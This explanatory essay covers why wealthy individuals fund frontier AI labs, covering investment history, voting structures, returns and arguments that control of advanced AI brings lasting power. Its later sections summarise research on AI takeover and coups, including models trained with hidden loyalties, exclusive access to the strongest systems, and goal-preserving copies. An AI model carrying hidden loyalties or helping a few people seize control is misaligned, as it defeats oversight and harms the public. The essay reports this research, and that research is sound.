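# Why wealthy individuals fund or acquire frontier AI developers, and what influence they seek

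## Who has paid for frontier AI developers, and what their money buys

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known of the handful that exist are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Since about 2010, a small number of very rich people have founded such companies, funded their early years or tried to buy them, and Musk has done all three. Some say they expected a large return, others that they wanted lasting control over a technology they thought would reshape the world, and others that they feared what would happen if less careful people developed it first. Outsiders often suspect other motives. Judging these explanations requires knowing who paid, when, and what they got in return.

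Labs need a great deal of money to make and run their models. To make one, a lab runs vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It pays for the chips, electricity and researchers before it has anything to sell, then needs more chips to serve customers. People in the industry call this processing capacity "compute". Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, and made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. SpaceX's AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*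 (2026) gives a loss of only about $1.2 billion for the same year because it excludes wear on equipment, pay in shares and some one-off charges.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so past spending does not explain the sums investors have put in. It had mostly promised to spend money later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Wall Street Journal tally of around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements, payable over seven to ten years and mostly impossible to cancel. His own total for Anthropic's compute commitments is roughly $800 billion. Cash is useful to a lab even while unspent, because suppliers are unlikely to build data centres for a customer that has no money.

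### The funders, by date

- 2010 to 2014: DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, took early money from Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and venture investor, from Musk, and from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype. Google bought the company in January 2014, at a price that press reports put anywhere from $400 million to $650 million.
- December 2015: Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Far less arrived. OpenAI later counted under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.
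- May 2021: Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. The founders had left OpenAI because they doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).
- April 2022: Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second round, of $580 million. FTX collapsed that November, and its bankruptcy estate later sold the shares.
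- July 2023: Musk announced xAI, a lab of his own.
- 2024 and 2025: Gulf states came in. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX bought into OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund into xAI and Anthropic. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that Masayoshi Son runs, agreed in March 2025 to lead a round of up to $40 billion in OpenAI.
- February 2026: SpaceX bought xAI, which had absorbed Musk's social network X a year earlier.
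- June 2026: SpaceX listed on the stock market. Trading began on 12 June, and SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) puts the proceeds at about $85.7 billion.
- November 2026: Anthropic followed on 19 November. The public offering came to about $93.5 billion, by the count of Anthropic (2026), and seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of stock in a private sale.

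Some reports give lower figures for these listings. SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk's SpaceX pops 20%* (2026) gives $75 billion for SpaceX, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives $81.3 billion for Anthropic. Both figures leave out the extra shares that the banks running each sale bought under an option.

The change of scale matters more than any single entry. Anthropic raised nearly a thousand times as much in November 2026 as it had in the round that Tallinn led five and a half years before. No private fortune could cover the later round, and even Musk now pays for his lab through a company with outside shareholders. A funder who wants a personal position in a lab therefore does best to fund it early, when the sums are small and the founders have few other offers. Early money is also the most likely to be lost, which is one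 reason it is hard to tell a believer from a speculator at that stage.

Some of the wealthy owners became rich through the lab itself rather than buying into it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his six co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, which The Paypers valued at roughly $150 billion at the offer price. They had no such fortune to invest, so although one can still ask what they want from control, the answer can't be inferred from a decision to invest one.

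### Ways in, and the terms of a stake

A rich person can fund a lab by donating, taking a minority stake, founding a new one or buying an existing one outright. Someone who donates to a non-profit gets no shares. The donor may get a seat on the board, but has little recourse if the organisation later changes course, as in Musk's long dispute with OpenAI. A minority stake, such as Tallinn's in Anthropic, is too small to control the company by itself. Founding a lab gives control from the first day, but the founder must then build what others already have. Buying a lab outright gives full control at once but requires a willing seller, as when Google bought DeepMind. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was mainly a formality, because Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats the merger, for accounting purposes, as one between entities under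 common control.

A shareholder's rights depend on the terms of the share. An economic share is the part of a company's value that a holder owns, and a voting share is the part of the shareholder vote that the holder casts. The two are equal in a simple company but differ widely in most frontier labs, usually because of a dual-class structure, in which insiders hold stock with more votes than the stock sold to the public. Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 80 shares carry one vote each. The founder then casts 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, while owning a fifth of the company's value. SpaceX uses the same ten-to-one ratio. Fortune (2026) reported that before SpaceX's filing came out, officials from CalPERS, the California public pension fund, and from New York objected in a letter that the arrangement would give Musk 79% control with 42%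 of the equity. SpaceX itself expected him to hold about 83.5% of the votes after the sale.

Anthropic's founders also keep majority voting control, but through a different structure. They own a company, Founder LLC, which holds one special share. That share has no claim on profits but always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The seven founders can therefore sell most of their own stock without losing their majority, unlike the founder in the 20-share example.

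Non-voting stock gives its holder a claim on the company's value but no vote, except on a few matters where the law requires one. In November 2026, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies paid $26.0 billion for non-voting stock in Anthropic, at the same $83 a share that the public paid for voting shares. The terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) suggest that the prices matched because the non-voting shares generally become voting shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so both kinds have the same resale value.

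A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares later, often at the next funding round or at a listing. Until then the lender normally has no shareholder's vote. Notes let a funder put money in before anyone has settled what the company is worth. They can also increase the losses a company reports. As Anthropic's value rose in the first half of 2026, so did the value of what it owed its noteholders, and it had to record the increase as a cost. Notes and similar instruments accounted for about $72 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss for the period, although no cash left the company for that part of the loss.

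What a funder's money buys also depends on the developer's legal form. A non-profit has no owners, and in the United States a state attorney general can step in if it strays from its charitable purpose. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty is weaker than it sounds, because the directors decide how to strike the balance and, under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it. As a further check, Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors.

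Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions, so an investor may ask for a board seat in return for investing. That director owes a duty to the company, even when the investor who chose them would prefer something else. A board observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers but does not vote. Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor, took an observer seat on the company's board in late 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

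### What a funder may want to influence

The narrowest kind of influence is over the lab's own decisions about who runs it, which models it trains, when it releases them and who it sells to. Funders can gain this influence through votes, board seats and contracts.

A wider aim is to influence the direction of the technology. A funder may care how fast AI advances, whether safety research keeps pace, or which lab first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Pursuing these aims does not require voting rights. A funder can give money to a lab whose plans they already like, expecting this to make it more influential in the field, or can start a competitor that other labs have to respond to.

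Influence over society and government extends beyond the AI industry to laws, public contracts and public opinion. Owning a frontier lab may be enough to provide this influence. Ministers take calls from a lab's owner that they would not take from a rich person with a good argument, even if the owner has no part in developing the models.

Funders can have one of these aims without the others, and one means of pursuing them without another. Nvidia, Broadcom and the other chip companies that bought Anthropic's non-voting stock have almost no say in shareholder votes, but Anthropic cannot train its next model without hardware from companies like them. Funders who want influence may also fail to get it. Musk's money helped start OpenAI, but he had no control of it when he left its board in 2018.

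### How to tell what a funder wanted

Nobody can observe a motive directly, and people with several motives may not know which one led them to act. Four kinds of evidence are available.

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of funders' motives and the easiest to produce. They show which justification a funder is willing to defend and give others a standard by which to judge the funder's conduct later, but they do not show that the justification was the real motive. Anthropic described its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That may be true, but the prospectus was meant to sell shares on terms that leave those founders in charge. Securities law makes the figures in a prospectus somewhat more credible, because a company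 can be sued over false ones, but it does much less to test whether the company is sincere about its mission.

Lawsuits between funders and founders bring private messages to light. People write more freely to colleagues than to the press, and the messages date from the time of the decision, before anyone knew the outcome. But the parties to a lawsuit choose what to put forward, and an email to a business partner is often meant to persuade. In a 2017 email that became public through Musk's litigation with OpenAI, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever worried that the terms under discussion could leave Musk in sole control of AGI. The email is good evidence of what Sutskever feared, but weaker evidence of what Musk intended.

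The rights that a funder negotiated are harder to fake, because the funder had to give up money or goodwill to get each one. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts Anthropic filed, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. The revenue condition points to an ordinary concern for returns. The cap is more ambiguous, because it could reflect Anthropic's wish to stay independent or Amazon's wish to keep its distance. A missing right is even harder to interpret, since the funder may not have wanted it, may have asked for it and been refused, or may have feared the competition authorities.

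How a funder acted when aims conflicted is the best of the four kinds of evidence, and the rarest. If a funder claims to care about both safety and profit, choices that serve both reveal little about which matters more. Musk's companies offer a small test of whether he puts income or rivalry first. He owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, yet SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). This suggests that he put income first, but only if xAI had a use for those chips. If they would otherwise have stood idle, Musk gave up little by renting them out, and the contract doesn't show which aim he puts first.

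## The view that they want financial returns

The simplest explanation is that wealthy people fund AI labs to make money. A venture capital firm, which invests other people's money in young companies, expects to lose on most of them and profit from a few. Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund has backed several labs, therefore argues in *Zero to One* (2014) that a fund should back only companies that could each repay the whole fund. Someone who puts equal sums into 100 companies, loses everything on 99 and gets back 650 times their money on the last ends up with 6.5 times what they started with. A company whose software might do many kinds of paid work is an obvious candidate for such a large return, whatever the investor thinks about the future of humanity.

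Anthropic's sales grew fast enough to reward investors who reasoned this way. Sales were only about $41 million in 2023, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, and about 400 times that in the first half of 2026 alone.

### Eric Schmidt's stake in Anthropic

According to a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed people, Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, put "tens of millions of dollars" into Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 and owned around 1% of the company in October 2026 (*Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake*, The Straits Times). The data company PitchBook puts Anthropic's valuation at the time of that round at $461 million. In November 2026, the IPO price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 3,250 times as much (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

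Schmidt's own return is much smaller, because of dilution. A company usually raises money by issuing new shares, so each old share becomes a smaller part of a larger company. Some of the rise in the valuation is simply the cash that later investors paid in. An early investor's return follows the price of a share:

growth in share price = growth in valuation ÷ growth in the number of shares

Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists Anthropic's valuation and share price at each funding round since 2023 on its page *Anthropic stock*. Dividing the valuation by the share price gives the approximate number of shares. The last column below follows an investor who held 1% in May 2026 and never bought or sold.

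| Date | Valuation | Price per share | Shares (approx.) | Investor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $4.55 billion | $11.23 | 0.41 billion | 4.0% |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $56.09 | 1.10 billion | 1.5% |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $140.97 | 1.30 billion | 1.3% |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $259.14 | 1.47 billion | 1.1% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $589.01 | 1.64 billion | 1.0% |
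| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $830 | 1.8 billion | 0.9% |

The figures make sense only if Anthropic split each share into about ten before it listed, so the November price is about ten times the split-adjusted price. From May 2023 to the listing, the valuation rose about 330-fold and the share price about 74-fold. CzechCrunch's *Miliony dolarů pro zaměstnance, jackpot pro investory*, published after the listing, put Schmidt's stake at 0.9%, which matches the table.

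The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what he paid. If he never traded, he held about 4% just after the May 2023 round. New shares made up about a tenth of the company in that round, so he held about 4.5% before it. He held more than that in 2021, because Anthropic also issued shares in 2022. At a valuation of $461 million, 4.5% cost about $21 million, which is probably the least he spent. His shares were worth about $13.6 billion at the offer price, so he made at most about 650 times his money, or about 270 times if he put in $50 million.

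Newspaper reports of a $20 billion windfall assumed a listing at $2 trillion. The gain is also still mostly on paper, because most investors from before the listing must wait 180 days to sell the bulk of their shares. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*), and within days they had fallen below $83.

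Schmidt has given no reason for the investment, and both he and Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg. His investment looks like an ordinary venture deal. PitchBook links his investment vehicles to hundreds of deals, and one of those vehicles invested early in Uber, in 2011, long before he had a particular interest in AI companies. He has also backed the French lab Mistral, Reflection AI and World Labs. Another of his AI investments, Inflection, did far less well. Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024, and press reports said its investors got back little more than they put in. Schmidt does not appear among the Anthropic directors whose shareholdings Financial Express listed from the prospectus.

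Schmidt had unusual access to Dario Amodei. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall*, reports that Cami Clark, a former girlfriend of Schmidt's who later married Amodei, introduced the two men, and that Schmidt visited the couple's apartment in 2018, three years before Amodei co-founded Anthropic. The friendship explains how Schmidt heard about the deal and perhaps why he trusted the founders. It doesn't show what he wanted from the investment, since venture investors find most of their best deals through personal contacts.

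### What the venture firms say

Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who became a venture investor, put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. He has said it was about twice as large as any first investment he had made in four decades, and he often says that he doesn't mind a high chance of failure if success would matter enough. OpenAI had just set up an unusual "capped-profit" company. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, or $5 billion in Khosla's case, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI dropped the caps when it reorganised in 2025.

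An investor who thinks they will most likely lose everything, and that even a 100-fold gain is a remote hope, expects to give up little by accepting a cap at that level. The cap can still cost them a great deal if the company succeeds. At Anthropic, the same cap on Schmidt's $21 million outlay would have reduced Schmidt's $13.6 billion by about $11.5 billion.

Thrive Capital, Joshua Kushner's investment firm, led OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. It invested about $1.3 billion and, according to press reports, obtained the right to invest up to $1 billion more at the same price the following year. Thrive very likely wanted this right for profit, since it is valuable only if the price rises and gives Thrive no influence over how OpenAI behaves.

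Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has explained his interest in less financial terms. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) he argued that AI would improve nearly everything people care about, that companies should build it as fast as they can, and that the greatest danger was China gaining the lead. His firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. The essay may well be sincere, but it also argues for the conditions under which those investments would pay best, so readers can't tell from it how much of his position comes from conviction and how much from financial interest.

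Anthropic's later backers were blunter. Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo Ventures, told CNBC that his job was "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Venture partners mostly invest other people's money, so one who spent it on a private vision of the future would be breaking a promise to the fund's investors, while a billionaire like Schmidt can spend his own as he likes.

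According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO is a win for venture*, Menlo invested more than $1 billion and held a stake worth about $23 billion at the offer price. Lightspeed turned about $3.5 billion into $25 billion. Iconiq declined to join a round, changed its mind two months later ("We screwed this up", one partner said), and went on to invest more than $6 billion, which became about $25 billion. That was only about four times its money, but its gain in dollars was larger than Schmidt's. This is why firms that care only about returns will still buy in late, when very high multiples are no longer available.

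The same history complicates the financial explanation, because professional investors mostly stayed away at the start. Some disliked how much capital Anthropic would need, and even in 2024 few well-known venture firms had backed it. Bessemer, which did invest, warned in a memo that April that it could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets. If the early investment had been attractive on financial grounds alone, more professional investors would probably have made it.

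Defenders of the explanation can answer that early backers had the same aim as the firms that declined but thought the odds were better. Venture investors make their largest profits when they are right and most of their colleagues are wrong. This answer is fair for Schmidt but weaker for backers who began to take AI seriously because they thought it might be dangerous, since their estimate of the odds and their wish to influence the outcome came from the same belief.

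### How a purely financial investor would behave

An investor who wanted only financial returns would not much care which lab won. They would sensibly hold shares in several competitors, give up voting rights for a lower price, and sell whenever the shares seemed overpriced.

Venture capitalists used to consider it bad manners to invest in rival companies, because investors often see a company's confidential plans. OpenAI reportedly asked investors in its October 2024 round not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. That custom has since faded. Founders Fund has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and was an early backer of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Sequoia, an OpenAI shareholder, put more than $2 billion into Anthropic in May 2026. Andreessen Horowitz has held stakes in OpenAI and xAI at the same time. Forge also lists it as an investor in Anthropic's May 2023 round, but that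 entry is doubtful because the same list includes the venture arm of FTX, which was bankrupt by then.

The large technology companies have invested the most. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated their holdings in March 2026, including money promised but not yet paid. Microsoft owned about 23% of OpenAI and had put $5 billion into Anthropic. Nvidia had committed $30 billion to OpenAI and $10 billion to Anthropic. Amazon, one of Anthropic's two largest shareholders, had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, of which $35 billion depended on conditions.

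Siegler calls these stakes "clear hedges" on the companies' own AI work. Google, for example, sells Gemini models that compete with Claude, but it also owns almost 14% of Anthropic, according to Under30CEO's *Anthropic IPO Prices Above Range in a Record Offering*. If customers move from Gemini to Claude, Google loses sales but gains as a shareholder. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts Amazon's and Google's combined stakes at about $316 billion on the second day of trading, more than twice what Anthropic's seven founders held. Companies that supply a lab with cloud computing or chips can also expect some of their investment back as revenue, which individual investors usually cannot.

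Siegler also thinks that these companies avoid controlling stakes only because control would raise alarm. That is a guess about their motive, but the type of shares they chose is at least consistent with seeking financial returns. Amazon's Anthropic shares include non-voting preferred stock, which can gain value without giving Amazon a vote. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a company filing that reports an increase of about $50.5 billion in the shares' recorded value in a single quarter.

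Other funders have concentrated their bets. Musk funds only his own lab. SoftBank's commitments to OpenAI as of early 2026 would total $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%, once fully paid. A concentrated bet can still be a financial one, because an investor who is confident about the winner stands to make more by backing it alone. But it relies on a strong opinion about one company, and funders who hold such opinions often want a say in how it is run.

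Selling is the hardest of the three to interpret. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion in 2024, but it had little choice because it had creditors to pay. At the listing, insiders other than the founders could sell about 315 million shares on the first day, worth roughly $26 billion at the offer price, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*. Many preferred to keep or add to their holdings. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said his company planned to hold its shares for a long time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Sequoia and Lightspeed reportedly planned to buy more. Investors who expect the price to rise or want to defer a tax bill have good reason to hold, so keeping the shares is not evidence of loyalty.

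### Founders who think about their own wealth

In 2017, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, asked in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He and his colleagues were then negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. The entry is more candid than the accounts founders often give, in which money is incidental to their mission. Musk's lawyers obtained the diary for his lawsuit against OpenAI, and the entry became public in early 2026.

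Brockman replied that Musk had taken lines from his personal journal out of context, and that the passages were about whether to accept Musk's terms. The fuller entry partly supports him, since he goes on to worry that those terms would destroy both the founders' ability to choose for themselves and the economics. But the journal still mentions the billion dollars. He was weighing money and independence together, as most founders probably do.

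Brockman's diary has an advantage over the emails in the same case, because he was not trying to persuade anyone when he wrote it. But it records a passing thought, and a person can wonder how to become a billionaire without making it his main goal. The jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity for their own benefit, because it found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026).

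Anthropic's founders have left no comparable private record, but their transactions are public. Each of the seven sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million but only about 1.4% of that founder's holding. Each has also pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropic causes, though the pledge is not legally binding. The pledge may be evidence of generosity, but a founder who honours it would still keep about $4 billion at the prices of the listing week.

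### Donations, refusals and demands for control

Several important funders did things that make little sense if they wanted only money. OpenAI's original donors could hope for no financial return beyond a tax deduction. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, although a chief executive in his position could normally expect a large stake. Musk pressed for control of OpenAI in 2017 and left when he did not get it, giving up any claim he might have negotiated on a company that investors valued at $852 billion by 2026.

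Defenders of the financial view can reasonably reply to the last of these cases that control can protect returns. A minority shareholder depends on people who decide when to issue new shares, at what price, and whether to sell the company. Someone who controls both sides of a deal, as Musk did when SpaceX bought xAI, can influence how much of the combined company each group of shareholders gets. OpenAI's early donors lacked such protection and had no claim on the for-profit company that grew out of their gifts. On this reading, a careful investor demands control when a great deal of money is at stake and no contract can cover every future decision.

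The reply does not explain the donations, and it fits Anthropic's founders badly. If they wanted control only to protect their fortunes, they would need less control as they held less of their wealth in the company. But their special share gives them the same majority however little ordinary stock they keep.

The reply is also too broad, because almost any demand for control can be explained as protecting an investment, whatever the motive behind it. A stronger test would be whether a lab's owner turned down an offer so high that keeping control could not plausibly earn them more. An owner who did so would be giving up money to keep the power to decide what the lab does.

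## The view that whoever controls advanced AI gains lasting influence

A lab's owner might refuse even an enormous offer because they expect control to bring them something the money could not buy later. Sam Altman expressed a version of this idea in 2019 while defending OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. He said a company with AGI might capture most of the value in the future of the universe, and that no single group of investors should have that. Elon Musk shares the view, though in public he has usually worried about someone else owning such a company.

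The argument has five steps:

1. AI comes to do most of the work that people now do for pay.
2. Most income then goes to the owners of AI and of the machines that run it.
3. An early lead grows, because wealth earns more wealth and good AI helps to build better AI.
4. AI replaces the soldiers, officials and staff whose cooperation every ruler now needs.
5. Whoever leads at that point can hold power for a very long time.

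Several writers supplied the steps in the argument that controlling advanced AI brings lasting influence, and most of them were warning against that outcome. If only the economic steps hold, early owners would become extraordinarily rich. But rich people die, pay taxes and fall out with governments, so the argument also needs the political steps to show that their influence would last.

### Machines do the work and their owners get the income

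Economists use "capital" for everything productive apart from labour, such as buildings, machines and software. In rich countries, its owners have historically received between 20% and 40% of all income, and workers the rest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Stanford economist Philip Trammell and technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why that share has stayed fairly steady. A worker can use only so many hammers, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less and the people who can swing them earn more.

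The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily firms swap machines for workers when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. If capital per worker doubles, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of

2^(1 − 1/σ)

Suppose capital receives 30% of income and then doubles relative to labor. Its share would fall to about 18% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 0.5, and rise to about 38% if σ is 2. Most estimates from past data put σ below one. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robots to push it above one, because machines would no longer need workers to be useful. Each further doubling of capital would then raise its owners' share of income.

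People own capital much less equally than they earn wages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If nearly all income came from capital, they think the income Gini could settle at around 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

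The fastest-growing companies are also often closed to ordinary savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel therefore advise anyone who wants their heirs or favourite causes to own a large part of the future to invest early in private AI companies, or start one, and to accept that they will probably go bust. This advice is for people who care about their place in the distribution of wealth rather than how much they can buy. In a fully automated economy, a modest index fund might pay for a very comfortable life, so someone who accepts the economic argument has little reason to bet on a single lab unless they want a large share of everything.

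The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that workers' share of income would fall to nearly zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, shows that this would happen only under one of two extreme conditions. Either machines must be perfect replacements for people in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires that the return on new capital, after wear and tear, always stays above the 3% to 5% or so that savers demand, however much capital there already is. Scarce land or energy could push the return below that level, and so could technical progress, since each new generation of chips cuts the value of the one before. Albrecht finds it quite possible that capital's share would rise to 50%, 60% or 70% and then stop.

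That would still be a huge transfer to owners, but workers would have income that they could save and governments could tax, and perhaps some bargaining power. Obsolescence also weakens the case for being early, because a warehouse of chips from 2026 may be worth very little by 2032. Early owners would hold their position only if they kept reinvesting. Trammell treats the assumption about unlimited growth as something to check against data. Forethought's interview with him, *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, covers how to measure whether capital is starting to reproduce itself.

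### How an early lead compounds, and how it disappears

Take two people who each start with $1 billion. One earns 12% a year, perhaps because they can buy into private AI companies, and the other earns 7%. After 30 years:

1.12^30 ≈ 30.0, so the first has about $30 billion

1.07^30 ≈ 7.6, so the second has about $7.6 billion

If two people start with equal fortunes and earn 12% and 7% a year, the first is about 3.9 times as rich as the second after 30 years. That gap is large but ordinary, and it would give nobody power over a country. If automation raised both returns fivefold, to 60% and 35%, the first fortune would be about 160 times the second over the same period.

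Few fortunes compound undisturbed for 30 years. The table shows how ordinary events change the result of the original example.

| What happens | First fortune ÷ second, after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 |
| Both pay 40% tax on each year's return | 2.3 |
| The first earns 12% for ten years, then 7% | 1.6 |
| The first loses three-quarters of its value in year 30 | 1.0 |
| The first owner spends 5% of the fortune each year | 0.84 |

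Losing a lead is the most likely of these for an investor in one lab. A company that customers choose because it has the best model can lose most of its value when another company has a better one, and a single 75% fall in value cancels three decades of higher returns.

Dilution also lowers an early investor's returns, but less visibly. Suppose a company's valuation rises 12% a year but it also issues 4.7% more shares each year. The share price then rises only 7% a year, and over 30 years a 20% stake shrinks to about 5% if its holder buys no more shares. If influence comes from votes, the smaller stake matters more than the lost returns. Anthropic's founders avoid this loss of voting power through their special share.

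Trammell and Patel argue that the future belongs to people who start out richest, save the most, manage risk best and can stop their heirs from spending the money. By managing risk they mean something close to following the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet so that the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth grows fastest. Investors who follow it bet heavily when the odds are good, but never so heavily that one loss could ruin them. In a note recommending the essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors would end up "controlling all the galaxies". That would require the descendants to leave the money alone for a very long time, which few families have managed. Trammell and Patel expect more trusts that forbid heirs to spend the principal, and AI systems that reliably enforce those terms.

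### Power without other people's cooperation

Money buys influence only while other people respect the owner's claim to it. The political steps in the argument are meant to explain how an owner could keep power even when others want to take it away. Their central idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other areas large enough to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom was concerned with AI projects and with AI systems acting for themselves, so he treats a human owner only as someone who might direct such a system.

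The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to rule the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that many of the restraints that keep people from exploiting such a lead would not apply to an AI system. For example, most people would not stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. A lab's human owner is subject to the same restraints, so the argument that a lead in AI brings lasting control is weaker for a billionaire than for an AI system. Some billionaires are less cautious than most people, though, and those who fund labs are among the least cautious.

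Rulers also depend on other people to carry out their orders. The attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard, since military robots and automated officials would obey orders that people would refuse. They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state might openly build systems loyal to one person. Someone inside a lab might train systems with a hidden loyalty, which could pass to later systems if the compromised ones helped to build them. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into computers better than anyone else can.

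A lab's owner is well placed to build hidden loyalties into AI systems and to keep sole access to the strongest ones, since labs train the systems and decide who gets access. But the owner would first need AI to do the work of the lab's own staff. Until then, many employees could notice a hidden loyalty or refuse to build one. Davidson and his co-authors propose that several independent groups check models for such loyalties and that no small group have sole access to the strongest systems. Their case rests on what AI may become able to do, and they offer no evidence that any owner wants or plans a coup.

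Trammell and Patel agree that automated armies would make revolts easier to suppress, but they doubt that ordinary people would lose all their leverage. In their view, people can have power because production needs them or because they can do serious damage. AI might give more people the ability to do such damage, for instance by making biological weapons easier to design. They hope that societies could use this threat to keep a say for everyone, without anyone carrying it out. Their hope assumes that the group with the most advanced AI could not disarm everybody else.

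### Why power might last

A lead in AI becomes lasting influence through lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) call a feature of the world locked in once its long-run outcome, previously uncertain, becomes much less uncertain. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

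The argument starts from why governments fall today, which includes invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion. AI systems would not age, and owners could copy them to many places. Digital storage can also preserve goals almost perfectly. If a computer keeps three copies of a piece of data, each with a 1% chance of an error, and goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 0.03%, or about 0.001% with five copies. A system's goals might still drift as it learned, so the institution running it could regularly start a fresh copy with the original values to judge what the others were doing.

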